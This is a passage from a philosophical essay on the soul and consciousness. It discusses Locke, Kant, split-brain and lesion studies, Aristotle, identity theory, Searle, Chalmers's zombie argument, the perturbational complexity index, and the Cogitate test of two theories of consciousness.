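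This objection does not apply to a property dualist, who thinks pain is a property of a particular brain and so has no pairing to explain. It does matter to someone who asks why she was given this body. If McKay's reply is the best a dualist can give, the only answer is that this soul goes with this body and nothing further explains why, even though believing in a soul seemed to make her question sensible and answerable. Swinburne thinks no law of nature could settle which soul a foetus gets, but he can add that God may have had a reason.

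### Souls that nobody would miss

John Locke raised a different difficulty in the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694). He described a man who believes that his soul once belonged to Nestor or Thersites, two of the Greeks at the siege of Troy, but who remembers nothing that either of them did. Locke thought the man plainly could not consider himself the same person as Nestor, whose actions are no more his than those of anybody else who ever lived. But if the man became conscious of one of Nestor's actions as his own, he would find himself the same person as Nestor. On Locke's view, being the same person depends on consciousness, not on having the same soul. Locke still thought it probable that each person's consciousness belongs to a single immaterial substance, or soul.

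In a footnote to the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant imagined a row of substances that pass on their thoughts, just as an elastic ball can pass on all its motion when it strikes another head on. The first substance gives the second all its mental states, along with its consciousness of them. The second gives these and its own to the third, and so on. The last would remember the whole history as its own, although the earlier states had belonged to other substances.

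So if my soul passed everything on to a new one at lunchtime, neither I nor my family would notice any difference this afternoon. My memory of this morning is therefore no evidence that I have had only one soul today. Kant said that the last substance in such a series would not have been the same person all along, whereas on Locke's view the person continues and only the soul changes. Both views are a problem for somebody who wants to know how she came by her body, because a history of her soul would not be a history of her if Locke is right, and she may have been in her body only since lunchtime if Kant is.

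The usual reply is that this confuses what makes me the same person with how anyone could tell. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, objected to Locke that consciousness of being the same person presupposes that one *is* the same person, so it cannot be what makes one the same person. I did things at the age of two that I have forgotten, but I was still the person who did them. A dualist can add that the same is true of bodies. If someone swapped my body for a perfect copy while I slept, nobody would notice, but it would be silly to conclude that my body does nothing.

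This reply shows that souls could matter even if nobody could detect a swap. But a camera in the bedroom would have recorded the exchange of bodies, whereas nobody can say what would reveal an exchange of souls. The soul plays no part in how people recognise a friend or trust their own memories. Kant's row of balls also weakens the argument from the self's unity over time, because the last soul in the row would feel that it was one continuous self.

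### What brain damage changes

In her June letter, Elisabeth raised another problem, which Descartes never really answered. If the soul can exist without the body and has nothing in common with it, she asked, why can a soul that has learned to reason well lose the ability because of some "vaporous condition of the body"? Neurologists have since collected many cases of people losing mental abilities because of a bodily condition, and the same happens whenever a patient is put under general anaesthesia.

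The best-known case is that of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont. In 1848, an explosion drove an iron bar more than a metre long through his cheek and out of the top of his head. He survived, but his doctor, John Harlow, wrote that a capable and balanced man had become fitful and obstinate, and that his friends said he was "no longer Gage". The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Harlow's description is short, and Gage may have largely recovered, since he later spent years driving coaches in Chile.

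Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a clearer case in 2003. A schoolteacher of forty began to have sexual urges towards children, and doctors found a tumour pressing on the front of his brain. The urges stopped after surgeons removed the tumour but returned some months later, and a scan showed that it had regrown. A second operation stopped the urges again. A single change in character could have coincided with the tumour by chance, but these urges came and went with it, so the link is almost certainly not a coincidence.

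Brain damage can also remove part of what a person is aware of. After a stroke on the right side of the brain, some patients ignore everything on their left, even if their eyes are healthy, and may leave the food on that half of the plate. In 1978, Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti asked two such patients in Milan to imagine standing in the cathedral square, facing the cathedral, and to say what they could see. The patients listed the buildings on the right. When they imagined looking the other way from the cathedral steps, they listed the buildings they had left out before and omitted the ones they had named. They remembered the buildings on both sides of the square, but could not bring to mind the ones on the left of the scene they were imagining.

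### Patients with divided brains

Split-brain surgery is directly relevant to the claim that the subject of experience has no parts. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 250 million fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing split-brain patients in the 1960s.

Split-brain experiments rely on the way the brain is wired. When a patient looks straight ahead, each hemisphere receives what appears on the opposite side of centre. Each hemisphere also mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left one can speak. An experimenter can flash a picture to one side, too briefly for the eyes to move, and then ask for an answer in words or from either hand. Patients could name a picture on the right. When it appeared on the left, they said they had seen nothing, but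 their left hand could pick out the matching object. Touch gave similar results. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) describes a patient holding a comb in her left hand with her eyes closed. She cannot say what it is, but if told to use it, she runs it through her hair.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who was shown "hot" on the left of a screen and "dog" on the right. The patient reported seeing only "dog", but drew a fire with the left hand. Neither hemisphere combined the words into "hot dog". *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) recounts another case, in which experimenters flashed a digit on the left and had the patient guess it aloud, while his own left hand pointed up or down to correct the guess.

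Many people concluded that the operation leaves two conscious minds in one head, but outside the laboratory the patients behave like anyone else and say they feel unchanged. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that even patients with a hand that moves against their will do not report a second personality taking control of it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the reports come from the hemisphere that can talk.

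Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, challenged the standard account. Earlier reports were qualitative, as Oxford University Press (2017) explained on its blog, so nobody could tell whether the link between the side where something appeared and the hand that could respond to it was absolute or only strong. Pinto's team extensively tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. As expected, the patients could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. But they could report whether and where something appeared anywhere in view, and often what it was. They did so equally well with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even when considering only the answers they were confident about. The team concluded that the operation had divided perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

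There are other ways to explain these results. De Haan and colleagues, a group that includes people from both sides of the dispute, list three:

- Information may cross through deeper structures that the surgeon leaves alone.
- Each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side.
- One hemisphere may pass hints to the other, for example by a tiny movement of the eyes or face.

Both of Pinto's patients had their operations decades earlier, so they had a long time to learn such tricks. Discover magazine quotes the team as saying that patients might develop ways to "re-integrate information across the hemispheres". The 2020 review concluded that the evidence could not yet settle whether a split-brain patient has one mind or two.

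Bekir and colleagues have since tested four new patients in Germany. Three had complete cuts and were tested between six and thirty-four months after surgery. The fourth, BT, still had about a centimetre of fibres at the back because the surgeon had to stop early. The patients had to count fingers held up to one side, show where they had been touched, and name objects by feel. Some tasks needed only one hemisphere, while others needed information to pass between the two.

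| Patient | Fingers counted: right side, left side | Touch located: with the same hand, with the other hand | Objects named: right hand, left hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BT (about 1 cm left) | 4 of 4, 4 of 4 | 10 of 10, 10 of 10 | 5 of 5, 4 of 5 |
| NR (complete cut) | 4 of 5, 2 of 5 | 7 of 8, 3 of 8 | 5 of 5, 3 of 5 |
| TJ (complete cut) | 3 of 3, 0 of 3 | 26 of 26, 4 of 30 | 6 of 6, 0 of 1 |
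| LJ (complete cut) | Not available | 3 of 4, 0 of 3 | 4 of 5, 1 of 5 |

Most of these numbers are very small, partly because the testers stopped when a patient became frustrated. NR's three correct names out of five hardly prove a deficit. TJ's results for touch are much more convincing. She also insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand when it held an object, although she could use that hand to show exactly where somebody had touched it. BT behaved as if he had never had the operation.

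The dispute was still open in March 2026, when both sides spoke at a symposium whose abstracts appear in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). Michael Miller, who works with the German patients, reported that some of them took a version of Pinto's test with eye tracking and showed no sign of unified control. His abstract includes no figures. Edward de Haan, one of Pinto's co-authors, defended the earlier findings, but he wrote in his abstract that the operation "does not necessarily create" two perceivers, where the 2017 paper had "does not create".

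Dualists face a problem whichever side is right. If there are two minds after the operation, then either a partless soul has become two, or a second soul has arrived or was there unnoticed all along. If there is only one, as Pinto's team thinks, that subject sees a shape on the left and a shape on the right but cannot tell whether they match. According to the unity argument, a simple soul brings sights and sounds together. Yet the soul is as simple after the operation as before, and the subject can no longer combine the two sights. In BT, a centimetre of nerve fibre was enough to preserve this ability, so the fibres seem to do the combining. A dualist could still say that a soul must *have* the combined experience once the brain has produced it, but this gives the soul a much smaller role.

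### The brain as the soul's instrument

Dualists answer all of this evidence by comparing the brain to an instrument that the soul uses. A pianist plays badly on a broken piano, but that doesn't show that the pianist is made of the same material as the piano. Dualists say that brain damage likewise impairs what the soul can do through the brain without harming the soul itself. Swinburne uses a similar comparison, in which the soul is like a light bulb that shines only in a working socket.

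Some disorders fit the comparison of the brain to a piano and the soul to its pianist well. After certain strokes, people know what they want to say but cannot find the words, and this makes them furious, as a dead key would a good pianist. But a pianist would notice the dead key, and damaged strings would not change her taste in music. The schoolteacher's tumour changed what he wanted. The patients in Milan had no trouble reporting what they imagined, but what they imagined had a gap in it. When TJ could not arrange some coloured blocks with her right hand, she blamed her eyesight, then did most of the puzzles easily with her left.

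The dualist can answer that the brain also supplies the soul with its perceptions, memories and desires, so a damaged brain sends it the wrong ones. Descartes, who thought that hunger and pain come from the union of mind and body, could accept much of this. Swinburne's bulb analogy allows for it too, since a bulb gives no light without current. But the more the brain supplies, the less belongs to the soul itself. If character, memory, imagination and the ability to compare two shapes all depend on tissue, the soul is left with experiences but no character of its own. Such souls would be as interchangeable as Kant's elastic balls. It would also be hard to say what someone could look forward to in existing without a body.

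In *The Immortal Mind* (2025), the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor and the science writer Denyse O'Leary interpret the surgical evidence instead as support for an immaterial mind. The publisher's page says the book draws on forty years of practice and more than 7,000 brain operations. O'Leary writes that the mind is "not merely what the brain does" and that it is immortal, in an article excerpted in Mind Matters' *Surprisingly Polite Response to Non-Materialist Book on the Mind* (2025). A review in the bioethics publication Dignitas says that she and Egnor trace reason, moral agency and personal identity to an immaterial side of human beings. According to Mind Matters' *Michael Egnor* (2025), they appeal in particular to split-brain surgery, near-death experiences in which patients seem to learn things they could not have perceived, and "terminal lucidity", when people with severe dementia become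 clear-headed shortly before they die.

Egnor is impressed that split-brain patients can have the brain cut nearly in half and still be one person. This is a real puzzle, and Pinto's results give his observation some support. But the surgeon leaves many deeper connections in place, and careful tests do reveal deficits. Having performed many operations doesn't help a surgeon much in detecting these deficits, because they don't show up in conversation. They went largely unnoticed until Sperry and Gazzaniga designed experiments to find them.

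Terminal lucidity is hard to explain on any view. If it happens as the reports describe, the disease had not destroyed the patient's memories, and physicalists have to explain how a dying brain could briefly recover the use of them. It doesn't fit the instrument theory well either, since a piano that is falling apart should not suddenly play better. The near-death cases would be the strongest of the three if researchers could confirm that a patient had learned something while the brain was inactive. To do that, they would need to know exactly when the experience took place, which patients can rarely establish from memory.

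A correlation between brain and mind shows little by itself, because two things can vary together without either causing the other. The tumour and the split-brain operations are better evidence, because surgeons changed the brain and the mind changed with it. They show that the brain affects the mind, but an effect can be a separate thing from its cause. Cutting the brain would change experience if experience *is* brain activity, and also if a soul needs a working brain in order to have experiences. No lesion study can therefore distinguish between these two theories, however many patients take part.

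The failure to find mental abilities that survive without the brain counts somewhat against dualism, and most against a soul that thinks without the brain's help. A physicalist has to expect every mental ability to depend on the brain, and would be refuted if one did not. A dualist could have expected some abilities to survive any injury, and older dualists did expect this of the intellect. If surgeons had found patients who could still reason with no working cortex, dualists would rightly have counted it in their favour, so they cannot treat the failure to find any as neutral.

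## What it means to call consciousness a property of the brain

People who stop believing in souls usually say that consciousness is a property of the brain. That sounds like a single theory, but it can express at least four:

- Aristotle held that the soul is the form of a living body, as an imprint is the form of a piece of wax.
- Identity theorists hold that experiences are brain processes, as lightning is an electrical discharge.
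- Searle holds that neurons cause experience, and that experience is a higher-level feature of the brain, as liquidity is of water.
- Property dualists hold that experience belongs to the brain but is not physical.

None of these theories requires a self that was placed in a body, although Aristotle was unsure whether this held for the intellect. The theories differ on whether experience is physical, so a person can accept one and think the others are badly wrong.

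### Aristotle's wax and flutes

Aristotle, in *On the Soul* (*De Anima*), used "soul" for whatever makes a body alive. Plants have souls because they feed and grow, and animals' souls also enable them to perceive. If an eye were an animal, he wrote, its soul would be sight, and an eye that could no longer see would be an eye in name only, like the eye of a statue. A soul is therefore more like a set of abilities than a ghost. A creature keeps its soul while asleep, just as someone who knows geometry still knows it while thinking about something else.

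Aristotle thought that asking whether soul and body are one was as pointless as asking whether wax and its shape are one. The shape is not a separate object, so we don't expect to find it elsewhere after the wax melts.

Earlier in the book (407b in the standard numbering), Aristotle complains that Plato's *Timaeus* and most other theories of the soul "join the soul to a body, or place it in a body" without explaining why the two belong together or what the body has to be like. In the Pythagorean myths, any soul could enter any body. Aristotle found this as absurd as saying that carpentry could embody itself in flutes, because an art must use its own tools and a soul its own body. He also argued that two things can interact only if they have something in common. Elisabeth put a similar question to Descartes two thousand years later.

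The flute example is a good argument against the idea that a human soul could move into a fish, since most of what a human soul can do needs hands or a voice. It is a weaker argument against the idea that my soul could have had a different human body. A carpenter can use another carpenter's saw, so a Platonist could say that my soul would have managed well in my neighbour's body. The wax example is more useful here because, although another piece of wax could have an imprint of the same type, this particular imprint (the token) could not have been in any other piece. If my soul is related to my body in that way, it makes no sense to ask why it came to this body rather than to my neighbour's.

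"Organisation" is only a rough modern translation of what Aristotle meant by form. He rejected a popular theory that the soul is a "harmony", the proportion in which the body's ingredients are mixed, partly because a proportion cannot make anything move. He also thought it was better to say that a human being pities or learns *with* the soul than that the soul does these things. He compared saying that the soul is angry to saying that it weaves or builds houses. This suggests that "I" refers to the whole living creature.

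Aristotle wrote that the intellect "seems to be an independent substance implanted within the soul", and he left open whether the soul might be related to the body as a sailor is to a ship. Anyone who cites him against the idea of a soul placed in a body has to ignore these passages. He was also trying to explain what living things can do, not really why there is something it is like to see.

### Sensations as brain processes

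Aristotle would not have called consciousness a property of the brain, because he thought the brain cooled the body. Smart (1959) mentions this mistake in *Sensations and Brain Processes* when he considers an objection to his theory. The objection is that a man can describe his aches accurately while knowing nothing about his brain, so the aches might seem to be something else. Smart replies that the same man can talk about lightning while knowing nothing about electricity, even though the flash he describes is the same thing a physicist calls an electrical discharge.

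The comparison came from Place (1956), who argued in *Is consciousness a brain process?* that consciousness could turn out to be a brain process, just as lightning turned out to be a movement of electric charges. He agreed that "I am in pain" does not *mean* that something is happening in my brain, and that one can say without contradiction that X is in pain but nothing is going on in X's brain.

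A correlation between consciousness and brain activity would not be enough to show that consciousness is a property of the brain. The tides vary with the phases of the moon, but a record of the tides is not a record of the moon. Place proposed that scientific and everyday observations are of the same event when the scientific observations, together with the relevant theory, directly explain the everyday ones. In lightning, for example, electric charges moving through the air produce the light that makes people report a flash. The moon explains the tide, but it does not explain as directly what a person measuring the tide observes.

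By this standard, brain processes have to explain what people report about their experiences. Place thought that they could, and that those who doubted it were making a mistake he called the "phenomenological fallacy". Suppose a man reports a green after-image. Nothing in front of him or in his brain is green. If he is describing a green object on a sort of inner cinema screen, physics can't account for that object. Place answered that the man is saying only that he is having the sort of experience he normally has when he looks at a green patch of light.

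This gets rid of the green object, but the man still has an experience, and that experience is what seemed hard to fit into physics. Place has explained how someone can report the experience without describing anything green, but not why having it feels like anything.

Smart accepted the theory mainly because it was simple. He found it "frankly unbelievable" that physics could explain everything except sensations, although he admitted that this was "largely a confession of faith". If sensations were something extra, they would need special laws connecting them to arrangements of billions of neurons, whereas every other basic law scientists have found concerns simple things. He also objected to saying that sensations are merely correlated with brain processes, because nothing can be correlated with itself. A detective can correlate footprints with a burglar, but not the burglar Bill Sikes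 with himself.

An identity theorist must hold that a pain and the corresponding brain process are one thing, in the strict sense in which seven is the smallest prime number greater than five. This is an advantage of the view, because if the pain of a burn is a brain process, it can make someone pull a hand away just as any other brain process can, without needing a gap in the chain of physical causes.

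Smart was least sure of his answer to an objection about properties. If a pain is a brain process, we recognise it by how it feels, while a physiologist recognises it by its electrical activity. So perhaps the process has two sorts of properties, and the feeling is not a physical one. In reply, Smart tried to describe sensations without saying what kind of thing they are. On his account, someone who reports an orange after-image is saying that something is going on in him like what goes on when he really sees an orange.

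I doubt that this is enough, and the lightning example helps to show why. Smart specified that he meant the public flash in the sky, not how lightning looks, which he took to be a brain state that the lightning causes. This is sensible for lightning, because a meteorologist can leave the look of it to people who study brains, but those people have no one else to leave it to.

### Searle and the liquidity of water

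John Searle thought that philosophers had made the problem harder than it is. *The Problem of Consciousness* proposes what he calls "a rather simple solution", in which processes at the level of neurons cause conscious states, and those states are features of the whole brain. Liquidity is similar. Water is wet because of what its molecules do, though no single molecule is wet. Likewise, nobody can point to a single neuron and say that it is thinking about someone's grandmother.

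Searle adds in *Consciousness* that being conscious is a condition of the brain, as being frozen is a condition of water, and not "some fluid squirted out by the brain". A physicalist could agree with this. But Searle also holds that experience has a "first-person ontology", meaning that it exists only when somebody has it. A pain, unlike a mountain, cannot exist unless somebody feels it. He concludes that experience is irreducible and that both dualism and materialism are wrong, and he calls his view biological naturalism.

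The comparison with water shows that a whole can have features its parts lack, but it gives less support to the claim that experience is such a feature. Water molecules attract one another strongly enough to stay together but can still slide past each other, so many of them together will flow and take the shape of a jug. Someone who knew all about the molecules but had never seen a liquid could in principle work out that water would pour. Nobody can make a similar deduction about pain. We can trace the signal from a burnt finger into the brain and explain why the person shouts, but we cannot deduce from this explanation that the burn hurts.

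In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2003) argues that physical accounts are good at explaining structure and behaviour, which is what we have to explain to understand water or genes. Consciousness is different because, once we have explained how the brain discriminates between stimuli, controls behaviour and produces reports, we can still ask why experience accompanies any of it. He calls this the "hard problem".

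In *Searle on Mind and Brain*, McGinn says that putting neurons together only gives you larger chunks of brain tissue, and he calls Searle's theory "at best a place-holder for a theory". He is right that the theory leaves out the main thing, an explanation of how neurons produce consciousness. But he goes too far when he suggests that no way of relating neurons to each other will ever produce it, since nobody being able to see how it would work is only weak evidence that it can't.

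When people say we have no idea how neurons could produce consciousness, Searle answers that we know they do, so we should try to find out how. A century before he wrote, explaining life through chemistry seemed just as impossible, and biochemists have since done it. Chalmers replies that people who doubted a chemical explanation of life were doubting whether chemistry could account for growth, reproduction and other things that organisms *do*, and it accounted for them all. With experience, it seems that something would remain unexplained even after scientists had explained everything that people do. This seems to me to describe the present situation correctly, though it does not show that the situation is permanent.

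Sepetyi (2019), in *John Searle's Naturalism as a Hybrid (Property-Substance) Version of Naturalistic Psychophysical Dualism*, argues that Searle confuses causing something with constituting it. A cause and its effect are normally two separate things, like a spark and a fire. Liquidity is not a separate effect of moving molecules, because being liquid just *is* having molecules that move in a certain way. If neurons constitute experience as molecules constitute a liquid, then experience is physical. If they cause it and it is irreducible, then it is an additional property of the brain, as property dualists believe.

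Searle denied being a property dualist, and the summary of Searle's *Why I am not a property dualist* (2012) repeats that neurons both cause mental phenomena and realise them as features of the brain. But Sepetyi points out that he wants to hold three claims together:

1. Experience is not reducible to anything physical.
2. The physical world is causally closed.
3. Experience has physical effects.

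Most philosophers think that at least one of these claims must be false. Physicalists deny that consciousness is irreducible. Dualists who believe that mind and body interact deny that physical causes are always sufficient, and other dualists accept that experience has no physical effects. Searle says we should abandon the old vocabulary of "mental" and "physical", but Sepetyi is probably right that changing the vocabulary does not make the claims consistent. Searle does establish that one can say experience belongs to the brain, and mean it literally, without having decided whether it is physical.

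### Zombies

Property dualists say openly that consciousness is not a physical property. Their best-known argument uses zombies, exact physical copies of us without experience, and Weir reworked it to argue for souls. My zombie twin would have the same neurons firing in the same order and would say "ouch" when it stubbed its toe, but it would feel nothing. Nobody in this debate thinks that zombies exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the claim is that physicalism is false if they are even possible.

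In Chalmers's more exact version, *P* stands for all the microphysical truths about the universe, and *Q* stands for some truth about experience, such as that somebody is in pain.

1. It is conceivable that *P* is true and *Q* is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Premise 3 is the least controversial. If physical facts fix everything, then once God had made all the particles and given them their properties, he would have had nothing left to do. If a zombie world is possible, he would have had to do more work to make anybody conscious.

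Chalmers's argument resembles Descartes's, but Descartes conceived of his mind without a body, whereas Chalmers conceives of a body without experience. His conclusion is therefore much weaker. If a brain just like mine could lack experience, then experience is something more than the physical facts about my brain. It does not follow that my experience could exist without a brain, so the argument does not show that anyone has a soul.

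**Denying that zombies are conceivable.** Some physicalists, such as Daniel Dennett, think that zombies only seem conceivable because we don't think the idea through. They say that once we have explained how a creature notices and remembers things, controls itself and reports on its own states, nothing is left to explain. On their view, claiming to imagine all of that without consciousness is like claiming to imagine a healthy body without health. Chalmers answers that this seems to deny something obvious and needs a very strong argument. He says comparisons with life or genes don't supply one, since in those cases there was only behaviour to explain.

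Chalmers supports premise 1 with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen red. When she sees it, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If she does, she could not have deduced this from the physical facts. Some physicalists reply that she gains only an ability, perhaps to imagine or recognise red, just as someone who has read every book about swimming still learns to swim by getting into the water. Others agree that she learns something but say it is a fact she already knew, in a new form.

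Physicalists probably more often reply by **denying that whatever is conceivable is possible**. It was once conceivable that water was not H₂O, and chemists had to do experiments to find out. But if water is H₂O, it could not have been anything else. Perhaps pain and a certain brain process are also one thing. If so, a zombie that had the brain process without the pain would be impossible too.

In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers argues that the water example does not help materialists. When I conceive that water is not H₂O, I am imagining something like a planet whose oceans contain a different clear liquid, which philosophers call XYZ. That planet is possible, and my only mistake is to call its liquid water. To make the same mistake about the zombie world, I would have to imagine a world that lacks only something that *feels like* pain, and wrongly call this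 pain. But whatever feels like pain is pain, so that mistake seems impossible.

The argument may be mistaken about the physics, a possibility Chalmers himself discusses. Physicists describe mass by what it does, so the zombie world might contain something that does everything mass does but is different in itself. In that case it is not an exact physical copy of our world. A physicalist can escape the argument in this way, but only by supposing that the inner nature of matter, which physics does not describe, somehow accounts for experience, and many physicalists would not consider that a victory.

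Others explain our difficulty by the way we think about experience. I think about pain by having it or remembering it, and I think about neurons with the help of textbooks. These two ways of thinking might be about the same thing, even if I could never reason from one to the other. Chalmers has a general reply, known as his "master argument", which applies to any feature of our minds that is supposed to explain the difficulty. If we can conceive of zombies without that feature, it is as hard to explain physically as experience is. If we can't, zombies have it too, so it doesn't explain how our situation differs from theirs.

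Murillo-Lara (2023), in *Leaving the Dream Behind*, objects that the second half of this reply gives the wrong reason why zombies cannot be in our situation. A physicalist might say, for example, that a zombie's concepts would work just as ours do but would have no experience to be about. Our concepts could then still explain why the connection between brain and experience seems so mysterious.

One reply to Chalmers is that the gap will close as we learn more about the brain. Chalmers distinguishes what is conceivable at first sight from what remains conceivable after perfect reasoning. I can imagine that a hard mathematical theorem is false, but a perfect reasoner could not. He accepts that only the second kind of conceivability is a good guide to what is possible. That seems right, and it makes his argument harder to refute with examples, but it also makes premise 1 harder to know. Arnauld's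 student could conceive of a right-angled triangle without the Pythagorean property because he had not seen the proof. Perhaps we can conceive of zombies because nobody has yet understood brains well enough. Chalmers would say that more physics would give us only more structure and behaviour, which wouldn't help. He may be right, but this is a prediction about theories that don't exist yet.

Zombies are also a problem for people who think they are possible. My zombie twin would say that it was conscious and would argue about the hard problem. A zombie Chalmers would write the same papers as the real one. If physical causes are enough to explain what people do, then the real Chalmers's experience played no part in making him write about experience. Property dualists can accept this, or they can say that physical causes are not always enough. I find both options hard to believe, though I also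 find it hard to believe that pain is nothing more than cells exchanging chemicals.

Rejecting the soul does not establish physicalism. Most objections to souls do not count against non-physical properties, although the argument from causal closure counts against both. A person could believe that she is only a living animal, not a soul placed in a body, and still think that a complete physical description of the animal would leave out her toothache. The mystery of consciousness is mostly about experience, and it remains even if souls have never existed. People who say that neuroscience has disproved the soul sometimes overlook this and conclude that consciousness is no longer mysterious.

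### Most of the neurons seem to matter little

Identity theorists and property dualists agree that human experience depends on what the brain is doing, so both can ask what sort of organisation it requires. It is clearly not enough to have a lot of neurons. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated that an adult male brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which about 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head, and only 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. (Cottingham's figure of more than eighty-five billion for the cortex is really the figure for the whole brain.)

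People can lose much of the cerebellum without any obvious loss of experience. They become clumsy and slur their speech, but they still see, hear and feel. In 2015, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without a cerebellum. She had not walked until she was seven and had never walked steadily, and she had a mild intellectual impairment, but she could tell her doctors that she felt dizzy. By contrast, damage to a much smaller number of neurons in the visual cortex can leave a person blind.

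The usual explanation for why consciousness seems to depend more on the cortex than on the cerebellum is their wiring. The cerebellum consists largely of small circuits that work in parallel and mostly independently, while areas of the cortex constantly exchange signals. This explanation is plausible, but wiring is only one of several differences between the two. The cerebellum also matters to mental life, since damage to it can affect planning and emotion.

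### Measuring the complexity of the brain's response

If consciousness depends on different parts of the cortex affecting one another, researchers should be able to test for this interaction by disturbing one part and seeing what happens elsewhere. Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues did this in 2013 with a measure called the *perturbational complexity index*, or PCI.

The disturbance comes from a magnetic coil held against the head. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a current of about 5,000 amperes passes through the coil for a few hundred millionths of a second, producing an electric field in the brain beneath it. Electrodes on the scalp record the response. Because a single response is hard to distinguish from background activity, researchers usually average more than a hundred.

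*Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the calculation in three steps:

1. Record the brain's electrical activity for about 300 milliseconds after the pulse.
2. Estimate where in the cortex the activity came from, and make a grid of places and moments. Write 1 wherever the pulse had a statistically significant effect and 0 everywhere else.
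3. Compress the grid with the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which counts how many different patterns it takes to build up a string of digits, and adjust the result for the size of the grid and the proportion of 1s.

For example, the string 0101010101010101 needs only three patterns: a 0, a 1, and then a copy of what has gone before. The string 0001101001000101 is the same length but needs six. If *c* is the number of patterns, *L* the number of cells in the grid and *p* the fraction of them that contain a 1, then

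PCI = (*c* × log₂ *L*) / (*L* × *H*), where *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

The denominator corrects for the limited variety possible in a grid with very few 1s or very few 0s. A large random grid would score about 1.

A brain can score low for two reasons. If its parts hardly communicate, the effect of the pulse stays where it started. If they all do the same thing, the effect spreads but is so uniform that it compresses easily. A high score requires many areas to respond in different ways. *Assessing Consciousness through Neurofeedback and Neuromodulation* reports that the response spreads across particular regions when people are awake, but stays at the stimulated site in non-REM sleep, when people often have no experiences to report.

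Casali's team found scores between 0.44 and 0.67 in healthy people who were awake, and between 0.12 and 0.31 in people in deep sleep or under an anaesthetic. In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested the measure on 150 people who could either say what they were experiencing or report afterwards whether they had experienced anything. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious cases without error.

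In 2015, Simone Sarasso and colleagues gave volunteers propofol, xenon or ketamine until they stopped responding. Those given propofol or xenon had low scores on the index while anaesthetised and reported nothing when they woke up. Those given ketamine scored about as high as when they were awake, and later reported long, vivid dreams. All of them had looked equally unconscious, so the index seems to track experience and not just the ability to respond, although the study had only six volunteers for each drug.

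Doctors would like to use the index on patients who cannot speak for themselves. Some brain-injured patients are "minimally conscious", which means that they show slight but definite signs of awareness, such as following a moving mirror with their eyes. Others open their eyes but show no such signs, and doctors call their condition a vegetative state or unresponsive wakefulness. Casali's team found scores of 0.32 to 0.49 in the first group and 0.19 to 0.31 in the second, which looked like a perfect division, but the numbers were small. Later results are less tidy:

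| Study | Minimally conscious patients above the threshold | Unresponsive patients above the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Casarotto and colleagues, 2016 | 36 of 38 | 9 of 43 |
| Sinitsyn and colleagues, 2020 | 92% | 4 of 11 |

The 2020 figures are from Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues' *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, which tested 24 patients. The unresponsive patients with high scores may be conscious and unable to show it, as the people on ketamine were, or their scores may be false alarms. Nobody can ask these patients about their experience, and the threshold was set using people whom researchers could ask, so I would treat a high score as a good reason to look harder for signs of awareness, not as a diagnosis. A low score is not conclusive either, because the index missed a few patients who showed signs of awareness at the bedside.

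### Two theories tested against each other

The index indicates whether a brain can support experience but not why complexity should matter. The Cogitate Consortium (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested two theories that try to explain this. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts information about it to many other areas. According to integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts affect one another as a whole. Its supporters expect to find the structure this requires mainly at the back of the cortex.

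Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions before anyone collected the data, and laboratories with no stake in either theory ran the experiments. Researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while recording their brain activity in one of three ways. Some were patients awaiting epilepsy surgery who had electrodes inside their skulls.

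Both theories got some things right. The researchers could tell from activity at the front of the brain what category of thing a person was seeing, as workspace theorists had predicted. At the back, activity lasted for as long as the picture was on the screen, as integrated information theorists had predicted. But each theory failed a test that its own supporters had agreed to. Workspace theorists expected a second burst of activity at the front when the picture disappeared, since the person becomes conscious of a change, but there generally wasn't one. The front also carried little information about some things that people could plainly see, such as which way a face was turned. Integrated information theorists expected areas at the back to stay synchronised with each other for as long as the person saw the picture, and the researchers did not find this.

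I think the failed predictions are more informative than the successful ones, because many other theories would also predict that the visual areas stay active while someone is looking at a picture. But neither failure disproves the theory behind it. The missing synchrony might have been too weak for the instruments to detect, and workspace theorists can say that people weren't paying attention to the picture's disappearance. The participants saw all the pictures clearly, so the experiment compared different experiences with each other, not seeing something with failing to see it. It could therefore show where the brain keeps information about what a person is seeing, but it did not directly test what makes the seeing conscious.

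## Whether the organisation alone matters, or also the living material

Someone who says that consciousness is part of the brain's biological structure could mean that it depends only on how the brain is organised, or that it also depends on the living material. If only the organisation matters, the structure is like an arch, which can be built from stone, brick or ice, and something made of other materials could share it and be conscious. If the material matters too, the structure is like a whirlpool, which needs something that flows and can't be made by carving its shape in marble. In that case, perhaps only living matter can have it.

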